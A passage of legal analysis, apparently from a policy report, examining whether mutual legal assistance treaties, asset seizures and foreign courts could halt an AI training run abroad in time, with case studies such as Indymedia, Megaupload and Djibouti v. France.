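A few countries have criminal procedures that come close to a stop order. Italian judges can order a preventive seizure (*sequestro preventivo*) of property if leaving it in use could prolong or aggravate a crime. In July 2012 a judge in Taranto used this power against parts of the ILVA steelworks, one of the largest in Europe, because of its pollution. If the data centre were in Italy, American prosecutors could ask for the same measure, although it is uncertain whether an Italian court would use it to stop a crime that mattered mainly to another country. The government may also intervene when a judge tries to shut down a valuable business. In December 2012 it issued a decree that let the ILVA plant keep operating, and the Constitutional Court upheld the decree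 the following year.

### Brazil's request to freeze two sets of accounts

In late 2008 Brazil asked the United States, under their MLAT, to freeze money in Connecticut and New York. Brazilian investigators alleged that Daniel and Veronica Dantas had defrauded the country's financial system, traded on inside information and laundered the profits, largely through two investment vehicles. The Justice Department applied to a federal court in Washington for restraining orders but lost because Congress had not given the court the power to issue them.

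The government relied on a 2001 amendment to a statute about foreign confiscation, 28 U.S.C. § 2467. The amendment let courts freeze property "subject to a foreign forfeiture or confiscation judgment". No Brazilian court had issued a judgment, and the investigation was still under way. The district court dissolved some existing freezes in March 2009 and refused to grant others in May.

Judge Kavanaugh's appeal court opinion in *In re Any and All Funds* (2010) upheld those decisions. He reasoned that Congress had often used "subject to forfeiture" for property that a court might confiscate in future, so the extra word "judgment" had to mean something. The government pointed to another part of the statute, which mentioned investigations still under way abroad. Kavanaugh answered that confiscation often has two stages. A foreign court may first order a person to pay a sum of money and only later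 name the property to be taken, so an American court could freeze the property between those stages.

The government also warned that suspects would move their money before trial and that other countries might stop freezing assets for the United States. Kavanaugh took these concerns seriously but thought Congress should address them. He was troubled that the government's reading would let a court freeze an American's assets for years on a foreign official's allegation, without an American judge ever reviewing the evidence.

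The case does not settle whether a treaty alone could supply such a power, because the government had based its applications on the statute and the court decided only what the statute meant. But the Justice Department could not obtain the freeze even with a formal treaty request, a willing central authority and identified bank accounts. A request to halt a training run would be harder to carry out, because prosecutors would be unlikely to find even an ambiguous statute to cite.

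The U.S. Congress changed the law 159 days after the appeal court's ruling. The *Preserving Foreign Criminal Assets for Forfeiture Act of 2010* (2010), which became law on 22 December 2010 according to Justia's *2011 US Code* (2011), lets a court restrain property before or after foreign forfeiture proceedings begin. That was fast for legislation, but a training run with 100 days left would have finished before the law changed.

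The same appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2013), upheld a restraint under the new power. The United States had sought it for Hong Kong, whose authorities suspected a businessman of smuggling, bribery and laundering the proceeds through American banks.

It remains a power over property, however. Suppose Britain asked the United States to restrain the chips of a British developer that was defying a stop order in Texas. In a case about a request from Curaçao, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2012) explained that the foreign offence must be one that would allow forfeiture under federal law if committed in the United States. The British request would probably fail this test, as a request for a search warrant would, even if Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act. If the request met the test, an order to keep the chips in Texas might be enough to preserve them.

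American judges have some stronger tools for preserving property. The domestic forfeiture statute on which these orders are modelled lets a judge appoint a custodian or receiver to take charge of it. A custodian who controlled the data centre could refuse to continue the run. But the custodian would have to protect the value of the chips, which fall in price as newer ones arrive, and so might sensibly rent them to another customer. The training run would stop, but the chips would continue to earn money for whoever ended up with them.

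### Provisional measures

The closest thing to an injunction in these treaties is a provisional measure, a temporary step the requested state can take before it decides on the full request. Article 24 of the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the European Convention on Mutual Assistance* (2001) lets the requested state take such measures to preserve evidence, maintain an existing situation or protect endangered legal interests. Article 18 of the Swiss act lists almost the same purposes.

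An AI regulator could argue from this language that public safety is a legal interest and that a dangerous model endangers it. It could also argue that the existing situation is an unfinished model, which changes with every further day of training. The subsidiary would reply that the existing situation is a working data centre, and that cutting the power would change it far more than leaving it alone. The subsidiary's argument on this second point is probably stronger, so the regulator should rely on the danger to public safety.

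Article 24 does not oblige a country to act, and any measure a country takes must comply with its national law. When a country takes a provisional measure, the Council of Europe treats this as a sign that the request meets that country's legal requirements. The article therefore lets countries use their existing powers early but does not give them new ones.

Swiss courts have dealt with many of these measures, and the reported cases mostly involve money and land. In one case, authorities in Luxembourg were investigating a man for forgery, breach of trust and money laundering. Shortly before the alleged crimes came to light, he had transferred his half of a house in the canton of Zurich to his wife. In April 2023, at Luxembourg's request, Swiss prosecutors seized the house by having the land registry block any sale, but the wife could still use it.

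The property owner appealed to the Federal Criminal Court. The court (Bundesstrafgericht, 2023) listed the measures that Article 18 can support: seizures, freezes on bank accounts, land registry blocks, and searches of homes and people. It then declined to hear her appeal because an owner can challenge a provisional seizure separately only by showing immediate and irreparable harm. She had described only what might happen if house prices fell or her bank withdrew its mortgage.

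Another case shows that Switzerland can freeze accounts before it receives a formal request. On 19 December 2016, Brazilian prosecutors told Switzerland that they intended to make a formal request in a bribery investigation and asked it to freeze several bank accounts in the meantime. Swiss prosecutors ordered the freeze 22 days later, on 10 January 2017 (Bundesstrafgericht, 2017). The Swiss Federal Office of Justice says such a freeze must end if the foreign state misses the deadline for its formal request.

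A provisional measure can also last a long time. The legal database Omnilex summarises a Swiss ruling on accounts that Switzerland had frozen at Russia's request. After the invasion of Ukraine, Switzerland could no longer assist Russia, but the court suspended the proceedings and kept the money frozen in case relations returned to normal.

If the data centre were in Switzerland, Swiss prosecutors might be able to stop the training run under Article 18 by seizing the chips or sealing the rooms that contained them, if the conduct was also a crime in Switzerland. The subsidiary could probably get a court to hear its appeal, because the Bundesstrafgericht accepts the loss of a specific business deal or the imminent breach of a specific contract as irreparable harm, and an AI company could easily identify such a deal or contract. But an appeal does not suspend the measure, so the chips would stay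 off while the court considered it, which could take up much of the 100 days.

The seizure would still have to serve a later step in the criminal case, such as examining evidence or confiscating the chips. Swiss authorities cannot take a provisional measure if the assistance it prepares for is clearly inadmissible or inappropriate. A request whose only stated purpose was to keep the model unfinished could be refused on that ground. None of these decisions ordered a company to stop an activity while letting it keep its equipment.

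### The Indymedia servers

In October 2004 a treaty request led to the shutdown of more than 20 news websites, although the prosecutor who made it apparently did not intend this. The sites belonged to Indymedia, a worldwide collective of independent journalists. They ran on two servers in London that Indymedia rented from Rackspace, a hosting company in San Antonio, Texas.

A prosecutor in Bologna wanted log files showing who had created and updated certain Indymedia pages. Italy sent its request to the United States in April 2004, and American authorities served a subpoena on Rackspace in Texas. On 7 October, Indymedia's servers went offline, and Rackspace told Indymedia that a federal order had required it to provide the hardware.

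The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group, represented Indymedia and persuaded a court to unseal most of the papers the following summer. EFF's *Indymedia Server Takedown* (2005) shows that the subpoena covered only log files. Rackspace then explained that its staff could not find the files before the deadline and had given the FBI copies of the drives instead. Privacy International's *International co-operation gone awry* reports that the prosecutor also said she had wanted logs and had not sought the seizure.

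It is unclear whether the logs existed. EFF's *Government Order Demanded Only Logs Web Host Rackspace Handed Over Server* says they did not. Indymedia had set up its servers so that they never recorded the internet addresses of readers or contributors. Rackspace said it eventually found the relevant files, delivered them and got the copied drives back, apparently before the FBI had looked at them.

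The sites were down for nearly a week. The FBI called this a brief interruption caused by copying. A similar accident could interrupt a training run, but a regulator could not rely on it to keep a model unfinished, because the developer would be free to restart the run once the investigators had their copies.

The British government said that no UK law enforcement agency had been involved, even though the servers were in London. The American authorities had dealt with a company in Texas that controlled the servers. In the example, prosecutors could likewise subpoena the American parent for any logs it could retrieve from the data centre, without asking the partner country for anything.

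### The Megaupload servers

The Megaupload case involved much more hardware. In January 2012 American prosecutors charged the company with criminal copyright infringement, money laundering and other offences, and put the losses to copyright owners at more than $500 million. The United States took over its web addresses, and the site went offline. At American request, police in several countries searched premises and seized property. In Ontario they seized 32 Megaupload servers from a data centre run by Equinix, an American company.

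Geist (2013), a Canadian law professor, points out that Megaupload did not contest that seizure. It did object when Canada's attorney general applied for an order to send the United States complete copies of all 32 servers. Megaupload argued that the servers held a huge amount of information and that little evidence connected them to the alleged crimes.

In January 2013 an Ontario judge declined to approve the transfer. The judge relied on an earlier ruling that permission to search a computer does not give the police access to everything on it, according to Slaw's *Access to Server Data for Foreign Criminal Investigative Purposes*. The servers would first have to come before the court so that it could decide what was relevant. TorrentFreak's *Canadian Court Refuses to Ship Megaupload Servers to the US* reports that the order described this as balancing the state's interest in evidence against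 people's interest in privacy.

The two sides then argued about who should sort the data. In 2015 a judge approved a plan to use a "clean team" of FBI investigators with no connection to the case. Megaupload and Equinix wanted someone independent to do it. The Ontario Court of Appeal found for Megaupload (TorrentFreak, *FBI Cannot Examine Megaupload Servers, Canada Appeal Court Rules*). Its decision in *United States v. Equinix Inc* came on 31 March 2017, more than five years after the raids.

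A regulator can take some encouragement from this record, because Canadian authorities took possession of working computers at American request and the legal dispute that followed lasted years. If the police had seized chips being used to train an AI model, the training would have stopped for all that time unless the developer found other chips or a judge ordered the seized ones returned. But Megaupload's website was already offline, so the company had little reason to fight for 32 servers. A developer in the middle of a valuable training run would contest the seizure from the first day.

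The United States treated a much larger group of servers differently. Carpathia Hosting's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Emergency Motion for Protective Order* describes 1,103 servers, holding 25 petabytes of data, that the company had provided for Megaupload's services. The U.S. government (2012) told the court that it had neither seized these servers nor placed them under a restraining order. It could close the website without holding them because it had already seized the web addresses. A training run does not need a public web address, so seizing web addresses would not affect it.

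### AI chips as evidence

A judge in the partner country would need reason to believe that the chips could help prove the suspected crime before authorizing their seizure as evidence. AI chips are not very good evidence, because disconnecting them from power erases their working memory, and with it much of what an investigator might want to see. The training code, logs and saved versions of the model are on separate storage systems.

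While the run continues, investigators can copy those files, photograph the equipment, record serial numbers and obtain the power bills. A judge choosing a proportionate measure would therefore ask why the police also need to remove thousands of processors. The Ontario judge was unwilling to send even copies of 32 servers abroad without first knowing what was relevant.

Cost would matter too. If the data centre had 50,000 chips worth $30,000 each, the police would be responsible for $1.5 billion of delicate equipment. Under the 2001 protocol, a country can ask the requesting state to pay extraordinary costs, and the Council of Europe lists storing, protecting and transporting seized property as an example. Cutting the power and sealing the building would be cheaper than removing the chips, but would make it even more obvious that the aim was to stop the run and not to examine the hardware.

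### AI chips as instrumentalities

Prosecutors would have a better argument that the chips are instrumentalities, or tools of the crime. In most countries a judge would need evidence that:

- someone had committed an offence, or was committing one;
- that person had used the chips to commit it or intended to do so;
- local law allowed confiscation of the tools used in that kind of offence;
- the chips might not be available for confiscation later if the owner kept them.

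Whether the chips count as tools of the crime depends largely on the charge. If training itself were the crime, as under the Sanders and Casar bill, the chips would be its tools, just as a printing press is a tool for counterfeiting money. The argument would be nearly as strong if the crime were defying a stop order, because the company would have used the chips to defy it.

The argument is weaker for an unlicensed export of the weights, because that crime may be complete once the weights arrive. The developer's lawyers could say that the chips merely used weights that another computer had unlawfully sent. If the crime were a false statement by the parent's chief executive to the agency that the run was over, the chips would have even less to do with it. Their logs could help prove that the statement was false, but the chips would not have been used to make it.

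Even with a good theory of the crime, prosecutors would have to explain why a restraint order was not enough, because chips bolted into racks in a guarded building are much harder to hide than money in a bank account. Their strongest answer is that each further day of use continues the offence. Countries with a power like Italy's preventive seizure can act on that ground, but in countries that allow seizure only to secure evidence or later confiscation, the judge might regard it as irrelevant.

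### Owners and other customers

The company that runs a model often does not own the chips. It may rent them from a cloud provider or lease them from a finance company, and a bank may hold them as security for a loan. Many confiscation laws protect owners and lenders who did not know about the crime. In the Megaupload case, the U.S. government noted that Megaupload had only leased its servers from Carpathia, and said it had not indicated that it wanted to forfeit Carpathia's property.

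In the example, the subsidiary would find it hard to claim innocence if it owned the chips and its managers had knowingly defied the order. A bank that had lent it the money to buy the chips would have a much better claim. The judge might let the bank take and sell the chips, which would also end the run, or let the subsidiary keep operating to repay the loan.

Seizure can also harm people who have nothing to do with the case. When the Indymedia servers went offline, so did an internet radio service and email accounts for several other groups. Kyle Goodwin, who filmed school sports in Ohio, had stored his videos on Megaupload and went to court to get them back, but the U.S. government opposed his request. Carpathia, which no one had accused of a crime, asked the court to relieve it of the cost of storing the data.

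An AI data centre can create the same difficulty on a larger scale. Suppose the training run used 30,000 of the centre's 50,000 chips and other businesses rented the rest. The police would have to identify the right racks and disconnect them without damaging the network, storage and cooling shared by all the customers. They would need help from the operator's engineers, who in this case work for the suspect. An independent operator could end the run far more easily by cancelling one customer's access in its software. If it refused, however, prosecutors would again have to find a law that allowed an order compelling it to do so.

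### Moving the run

A developer may be able to continue a training run elsewhere after police seize the chips. Hardware fails often in large training runs, so developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of everything needed to resume from that point. After a seizure, the developer would lose only the work done since the last checkpoint it still had.

Checkpoints are large but easy to move. In a common setup, a checkpoint stores about 14 bytes per weight, including the running values that the training algorithm uses to adjust each one, so a model with one trillion weights would have a checkpoint of about 14 trillion bytes. A connection of 100 gigabits per second could send it to another country in about 20 minutes.

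Finding enough replacement chips would be much harder. Suppose the seizure happened when 60 days of training remained, and the developer had another data centre with half the computing power. Finishing the run there would take about 120 days, which would give the regulator an extra 60 days to seek a second seizure. If the other data centre were in a third country, the United States would have to send a new request under whatever treaty it had with that country.

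Seizing the storage along with the chips would prevent this only if no recent checkpoint existed elsewhere. Police usually rely on surprise to stop suspects from moving evidence. Authorities can keep an MLAT request confidential, but they can't hide a stop order from the company it binds. The developer would know from the day the agency issued the order that its chips might be seized, and it could start sending checkpoints abroad that evening.

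## Grounds on which a state may refuse

A partner country could still refuse an American request that passes all the earlier tests. Assistance treaties list the grounds for refusal, and the lists are broadly similar.

The Council of Europe's 1959 convention allows refusal for political and fiscal offences. A country may also refuse if it believes helping would harm its "sovereignty, security, ordre public or other essential interests". *Ordre public* roughly means the basic principles of a country's legal order. A 1986 treaty between France and Djibouti uses nearly the same words and adds customs and foreign exchange offences. The American treaty with Britain leaves out fiscal offences but also allows refusal when a request would go against important public policy.

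Refusal is optional under all three treaties, so a country may help even when a ground applies. The US agreement with Hong Kong made several grounds mandatory, and national laws sometimes do the same.

| Ground | Usual force | Could the host of a valuable AI project use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Essential interests, including sovereignty and security | Optional in most treaties | Yes, easily |
| Political offence | Optional in most treaties | With difficulty |
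| Purely military offence | Optional, or outside the treaty altogether | No, if the developer is a civilian company |
| Fiscal, customs or trade offence | Optional in some treaties, mandatory in some national laws | Perhaps, if the charge is an unlicensed export |
| Unfair or discriminatory prosecution | Optional or mandatory | Only with evidence that the United States had singled someone out |
| Domestic investigation | Usually permits delay, sometimes refusal | Yes, by opening its own case |
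| Conduct outside the requesting state | Optional, where it exists | Yes, because the chips are on its own soil |

Lack of dual criminality is often a ground for refusal too.

### What a host country could argue

The usual essential-interests clause covers more than military matters. A government could argue that its own ministries plan to use the model, that the records would reveal weak points in its power grid, or that the data centre is central to its economy. The economic argument is the weakest, because France's representative told the International Court of Justice in 2008 that essential interests were a very narrow notion, and a court might not accept that one company's tax payments qualified. The security argument is much stronger, and the United States would find it hard to dispute after using national security law to control Anthropic's models.

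Political offences traditionally include treason, spying and crimes committed in a political struggle. Defying a regulator doesn't fit that description, although the 1959 convention covers any offence that the requested country "considers" political. Britain has a broader ground. According to the UK Home Office, Britain may refuse if the investigation or prosecution is politically motivated. The partner country might raise this objection in the American case if the agency had halted the run in that country but allowed a similar one in Texas.

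Britain may also refuse if there are substantial grounds for believing that the requesting country is prosecuting someone because of their nationality, race, political opinions or similar characteristics. The subsidiary's local engineers could raise this if American prosecutors charged them but not the American executives who instructed them. Britain may also refuse trivial cases, such as those where the loss, gain or damage is under £1,000. A developer might argue that disobeying an order caused no loss, but British officials also consider aggravating factors, and danger to the public would surely be one.

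Unless a treaty provides otherwise, the Swiss act on international assistance forbids help with offences against rules on currency, trade or economic policy. A Swiss court might well treat a breach of American export controls as such an offence. Defying a safety regulator would be harder to describe as a trade offence.

The partner country could also open its own investigation into the subsidiary. Under the 1959 convention, it could then delay handing over any property, records or documents it needed for pending criminal proceedings. It would have to hand them over eventually, but a delay of 100 days would still suit the developer. A genuine local investigation could help the regulator, however, because the local police might seize the chips for their own case.

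Some laws allow refusal because the conduct took place outside the requesting state. Australia may refuse if its own law would not punish similar conduct committed outside Australia. An EU country may refuse to carry out another's European Investigation Order if the alleged offence took place outside the issuing country and at least partly in the country receiving the order, where the conduct is legal. The United States can't use these orders, but the training run in the example closely fits this ground for refusal. If the parent's executives had directed the run from the United States, American prosecutors would argue that part of the crime happened there.

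### The American refusal to help France investigate X

The United States has refused to help French prosecutors with a criminal investigation that involves AI. The prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk's social media platform X for suspected offences that include complicity in distributing child pornography and the creation of sexual deepfakes (CP24, 2026). The investigation also covers how X's chatbot Grok came to produce deepfakes and Holocaust denial, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Snubs French in Case Over Grok Sexual Images, AFP Says* (2026). The prosecutors searched X's French offices in February 2026 and summoned Musk to answer questions on 20 April.

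On 17 April the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs told the French authorities in a letter that it would not help them investigate X. The office objected that France was trying to "use the criminal legal system in France to regulate a public square", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters. American officials said this was contrary to the First Amendment. *US Justice Department refuses to help French counterpart investigating X* (Brussels Signal, 2026) reports that they rejected several requests, including some to compel interviews with Musk and X executives, and called the investigation politically motivated. The Paris prosecutor's office said it had no knowledge of the letter and pointed out that the French constitution guarantees an independent judiciary.

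Fortune (2026) reported that Musk welcomed the refusal and posted "This needs to stop". He did not attend the interview. Lawfare attributed his position partly to the backing of a US government that shares his outlook.

Distributing child pornography is also a serious crime in the United States, but the Justice Department objected to what it saw as France's purpose in investigating. The partner country in the example could likewise argue that the United States was using criminal law to regulate its AI industry.

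The US government has also gone to court on behalf of Musk's companies. In September 2026 it applied to support X's challenge to a European Commission decision that fined the company €120 million (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that in July the US government had asked to join a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power a $20 billion data centre owned by Musk's AI company, xAI. Neither case involved a treaty request, but both show a government using legal resources to protect a valuable technology company. A country hosting a prized training run might do the same.

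### Djibouti v. France

In the leading judgment on refusals, *Questions of Mutual Assistance* (2008), the International Court of Justice decided whether France could refuse to give Djibouti a file on the death of a French judge.

Bernard Borrel was working as an adviser to Djibouti's justice ministry when he died there in 1995. In November 2004 a Djiboutian judge opened a murder investigation into his death and asked France for its file on the case, which ran to 35 volumes. In January 2005 a senior official at the French justice ministry wrote that he had asked for all steps to be taken to send a copy by the end of February.

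French law, however, left the decision to Sophie Clément, the judge in charge of the French investigation. She refused on 8 February. The file contained documents from the French intelligence services, and she wrote that giving them to a foreign government would seriously compromise France's fundamental interests and the security of its agents.

France did not pass these reasons on to Djibouti. In June its ambassador wrote only that France was "not in a position to comply with this request", and Djibouti never asked why. Djibouti took the case to the court in January 2006 and received Clément's reasons with France's written defence in July 2007.

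Djibouti argued that France should carry out its request because Djibouti had carried out French requests in the past. The court rejected this argument because the mutual assistance treaty required each country to assess each request on its own terms. It also held that a treaty of friendship between the two countries could not stop France from using a ground for refusal. Under a similar mutual assistance treaty, the United States could not insist on help with a stop order merely because the partner country was an ally or had received American help before.

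The court accepted that the treaty gave France "a very considerable discretion", but said France had to use it in good faith. It checked that the right authority had made the decision and that the reasons fell within the treaty's grounds. Clément's reasons met this test, although she had not explained why France couldn't send part of the file.

The treaty also required reasons for any refusal, and the court held unanimously that France had broken this duty. France said it had sent a letter citing the relevant article, but could not prove it. The court added that citing the article alone would not have been enough. A brief explanation lets the refusing country show its good faith and may help the other country revise its request to avoid the problem.

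Djibouti gained little from winning this point. The court held that France could still rely on its ground for refusal, so it did not order France to hand over any of the file. It also did not order France to publish the reasons, which were already public. It treated its finding that France had broken the treaty as a sufficient remedy. The judgment came more than three and a half years after the request.

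### How closely a court would examine a security refusal

In *Declaration of Judge Keith*, Keith (2008) thought the court should have looked harder at Clément's reasons. He agreed that judges should not reassess a country's view of its own security, but said they could ask whether the country had used its power to refuse for the proper purpose. Clément had mentioned an unrelated complaint, that a Djiboutian official had ignored a French summons. The sensitive documents came to only about 50 pages, and the French defence minister had not opposed handing over part of the file. Keith concluded that France had not yet made a lawful decision, but he would still have denied Djibouti the file because Djibouti had never followed up the refusal.

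A partner country's refusal on security grounds to help with an AI stop order would therefore get very light review. The right official would have to make the decision and give a short, honest explanation connected with security. If the data centre also trained models for that country's armed forces, saying so would probably be enough.

The United States would have a better case if the real reason for the refusal was unrelated, such as revenge for American tariffs, especially if a minister had admitted it. On Keith's approach, it could also object if the partner country withheld electricity records merely because the model's code was secret. Scholars have proposed fuller standards, and Briese (2009), for example, explores an analogy with how national courts review officials' decisions.

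Most refusals will never reach an international court. The International Court of Justice could hear Djibouti's case against France only because France agreed to it after Djibouti had applied. The United States has not accepted the court's general jurisdiction since 1986. Assistance treaties usually leave disputes to consultation. The Council of the European Union explains that consultations under the EU–US agreement take place between the United States and the EU, not with the country that refused. The EU might well sympathize with an American complaint, but it might also want the data centre to succeed.

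### Who decides, and what the company can do

The central authority usually makes the first decision. The UK Home Office says that Britain grants most requests and presumes in favour of helping, but its central authorities keep "a wide discretion". Judges may also be able to refuse. If Scottish prosecutors need a warrant to bring a witness to court, for example, the judge can refuse for any reason the judge sees fit. So even if American diplomats persuade the partner country's government to help, a judge there might still refuse.

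The subsidiary would have fewer formal rights. Treaties are agreements between states, and a company cannot usually force its government to use an optional ground for refusal. A challenge under domestic law may be more likely to succeed. In 2018 Britain agreed to give the United States evidence against a suspected member of Islamic State without an assurance that prosecutors would not seek the death penalty. The suspect's mother sued, and in 2020 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the decision broke data protection law. The United States then gave the assurance, and Britain handed over the evidence.

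An AI developer could try a similar argument if its logs contained personal data about engineers or users. Lobbying the government would probably work better. The developer would have advance warning from the stop order, so it could remind ministers of the jobs and investment at stake before any request arrived.

Ministers who want to help the developer may be able to leave a request unanswered instead of refusing it openly, so that they never have to give reasons. In September 2026, officials in Poland, Norway, Latvia, Britain and Germany complained that the U.S. Justice Department had not answered formal requests for help concerning the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to Raw Story's *Trump's DOJ ghosts five European nations hunting Jeffrey Epstein's global network* (2026), which relayed another newspaper's reporting.

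### Partial and conditional help

Many treaties require officials to look for a compromise before they refuse. Under the American treaty with Britain, the two central authorities must first discuss whether Britain could help on certain conditions, such as a limit on how the evidence is used. Officials could also remove sensitive material or carry out only some of the measures requested.

In the example, the partner country might send the data centre's electricity records, withhold anything describing the model's design, and decline to seize the chips. American prosecutors would have good evidence that the run had continued after the order, but it would still not stop. This would suit a government that wanted to stay on good terms with Washington and also have the model finished.

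### Laws that forbid companies to hand over data

If American prosecutors bypass the treaty and subpoena the parent for the subsidiary's records, a blocking statute may prohibit the disclosure. China's International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law of 2018 forbids companies and individuals in China to give evidence or similar help to foreign countries in criminal cases without official permission.

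China's Data Security Law, in effect since 1 September 2021, covers more than criminal cases. It forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without approval. The Chinese term for law enforcement is broad enough to include regulators, so the law would probably cover a demand from an AI agency. In serious cases, a company can be fined up to 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000) and lose its business licence.

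If the data centre were in China, these laws would also make it harder for a cooperative developer to prove that it had obeyed. The subsidiary could switch off the chips, but it would need Chinese approval to send the logs proving this to the agency.

American courts do not always accept a foreign prohibition as an excuse. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld fines of $50,000 a day on each of three Chinese banks that had refused to produce records for an investigation into North Korea's finances. The banks argued prosecutors should have used the treaty with China, but China had a poor history of supplying bank records that way.

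Like China, the United States has such laws. They generally forbid email providers to give the contents of messages directly to a foreign government unless that government has a special agreement with the United States. Governments without an agreement must use a treaty request to get them.

### The Hong Kong suspensions

A state may also suspend the treaty itself over a political dispute. After Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong on 30 June 2020, Canada, Australia, Britain and New Zealand suspended their extradition agreements with the territory. Hong Kong, on Beijing's instructions, suspended both its extradition and mutual legal assistance agreements with all four. The United States suspended its extradition agreement with Hong Kong on 19 August, and Hong Kong suspended their mutual legal assistance agreement the next day.

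These governments were worried about sending people to Hong Kong to face political charges. The suspensions also removed the treaty duty to help with bank records in ordinary fraud and drug cases.

Formal withdrawal from a treaty is usually slower. It takes six months under both the 1959 convention and the EU–US agreement, so a country that wanted to protect a training run with 100 days left would do better to refuse the request. But a demand to seize a prized data centre could cause a dispute as serious as the one over Hong Kong, so the Justice Department would have to consider whether halting one run was worth risking the partner country's help with other cases.

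### Whether the grounds should be so broad

Broad grounds for refusal protect countries from requests they would find intolerable. Suppose a Chinese regulator ordered a Chinese developer to halt a training run in Texas, and Chinese prosecutors then asked the United States for the model's weights as evidence. Few American officials would want a treaty that obliged them to send the weights. A government could also use a stop order to slow a foreign rival or silence a chatbot that criticised it.

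A practical argument for letting states refuse on security grounds is that they might otherwise not sign an assistance treaty at all. A treaty that works for fraud and drug cases is useful even if it sometimes fails in a case about AI.

Security and other essential interests are strongest as grounds for refusal in the cases that would worry an AI regulator most. A more capable model is more likely to be dangerous, but it is also more valuable to the host country's economy and armed forces, so the host has a better security argument for protecting it. The International Court of Justice described the purpose of the treaty between France and Djibouti as assistance to the fullest extent possible. Such a treaty would give an AI regulator little help if every important data centre counted as an essential interest.

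Countries have agreed to narrow some grounds for refusal. A 1978 protocol to the European convention stops its members from refusing merely because an offence is fiscal, and the UN conventions on organised crime and corruption forbid refusal on the ground of bank secrecy. Governments could agree not to refuse an AI request merely because a project was commercially valuable. But both UN conventions still allow refusal to protect sovereignty, security and other essential interests, and governments would be even less likely to give up that right for advanced AI.

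## How long requests take, compared with a training run

A willing partner country may still help too late. The delay is hard to measure exactly because many governments don't record or don't publish how long they take. Eight of the countries that answered a questionnaire for the G20 Anti-Corruption Working Group's *Accountability Report on Mutual Legal Assistance* (2023) could not supply figures on their corruption requests. Some cited confidentiality, and others had no system for collecting the data.

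The best-known estimates are more than ten years old. In December 2013, a review group set up by President Barack Obama reported that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests. A year later, a committee of countries in the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty, found that requests for electronic evidence normally seemed to take six to 24 months.

More recent evidence comes mostly from practitioners' accounts. European officials still describe delays of several months to over a year when they seek the contents of communications from abroad. In a survey for Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026), 73% of judicial authorities in the EU named the length of the procedure as a main problem in getting electronic evidence from non-EU countries in 2024, compared with 38% for requests within the EU. The survey had just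 63 responses, and these figures don't measure how long requests took, but they give little reason to think that requests have become much faster.

The ten-month average covers requests made to the United States, but in the example the United States is making the request. A European central authority might have a shorter queue. In 2014 EU countries sent about 1,700 requests to the United States and received fewer than 400, according to the Council of the European Union. But American officials also wanted faster answers from Europe.

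### Where the time goes

Drafting takes time because the request has to persuade officials who know nothing about the case. The UK Home Office asks for a summary of the facts, the text of the law that the suspect allegedly broke, and an explanation of why the evidence can only come from Britain. The request must also show how the evidence connects to the offence, not just state that it is relevant. Prosecutors enforcing a new AI law would have no earlier request to copy.

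The G20 Anti-Corruption Working Group lists incomplete requests and language requirements among the main causes of delay. Some countries process a request in fewer than five steps and others need more than ten.

European requests to the United States for the contents of emails often stalled because they did not show probable cause, the standard an American judge requires for a search warrant. Requests that met it could wait again while American officials carried them out. An American request to search a data centre abroad could stall in the same way, since a judge in the partner country would apply a local standard that American prosecutors might fail to meet.

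Some of the delay comes from paperwork. In 2016, some European requests still reached the United States in hard copy. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe is modernising its mutual legal assistance procedures* (2025) describes a new protocol, opened for signature in Valletta in September 2025, that should speed up requests with digital tools. Under the protocol, a country may still ask for originals or certified copies, according to the Council of Europe.

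The company can add the longest delay of all. The Canadian dispute over copying Megaupload's servers lasted more than five years.

Suppose a request about the training run goes unusually well. Prosecutors draft it in 10 days and translators take 5. The two central authorities take a combined 20 days, and a local judge approves a seizure 10 days later. The subsidiary appeals, and the court suspends the seizure for 30 days while it decides. The police could then act on day 75, when three-quarters of the remaining training would be complete.

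### How long a training run lasts

The research group Epoch AI lists training times for many well-known models. OpenAI's GPT-4 took 95 days to train, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 100, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 89, and xAI's Grok 3 took 90. Grok 3 came out in February 2025, and the list has no training time for any leading model released since then.

Current runs may be longer. Epoch AI estimates that training times for the largest language models have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. At that rate, a run similar to Grok 3's, which took 90 days, would take about 165 days in December 2026. This is a rough guess, because the four runs above cover about two years and show no growth.

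Training runs may be limited to about nine months, because a developer that starts a very long run commits itself to today's methods and chips, and a rival that waits for better ones could start later and still finish with a better model. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* disputes the theoretical model behind this estimate, arguing that two of its assumptions are false and that data on past runs do not support its account of how researchers behave. Nine months is still a reasonable figure for a very long run.

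If the run in the example lasts 165 days, the agency issued its order on day 65, with 39% of the training complete. The table shows how much more of the training the subsidiary could finish before legal assistance arrived, if prosecutors sent the request on the day of the order and training continued at a steady rate.

| Time until help arrives | Basis for the figure | Share of the remaining 100 days completed | Share of the whole run completed |
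|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | American help with data in the gravest emergencies | 1% | 40% |
| 22 days | Switzerland's freeze of bank accounts for Brazil | 22% | 53% |
| 75 days | The unusually smooth request imagined above | 75% | 85% |
| 6 months (fast) | Lower end of the 2014 range | All, about 80 days earlier | 100% |
| 10 months (typical) | American average reported in 2013 | All, about 200 days earlier | 100% |
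| 24 months (slow) | Upper end of the 2014 range | All, about 630 days earlier | 100% |

An earlier stop order would not solve the problem. If prosecutors sent their request on the first day of a nine-month training run, an answer after six months would arrive with two-thirds of the training complete, and one after ten months would arrive a month after training ended.

### Faster ways to get data

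A prosecutor can ask for an ordinary request to be given priority. The UK Home Office tells foreign authorities to mark such requests "URGENT" and explain why. Its listed reasons include that "the offending is ongoing", which would fit a training run that continued in breach of a criminal law. The Home Office promises to consider the reason but sets no deadline. Elsewhere, urgent requests often get late replies, which 38% of the EU respondents to Europol and Eurojust named as a main problem with non-EU countries.

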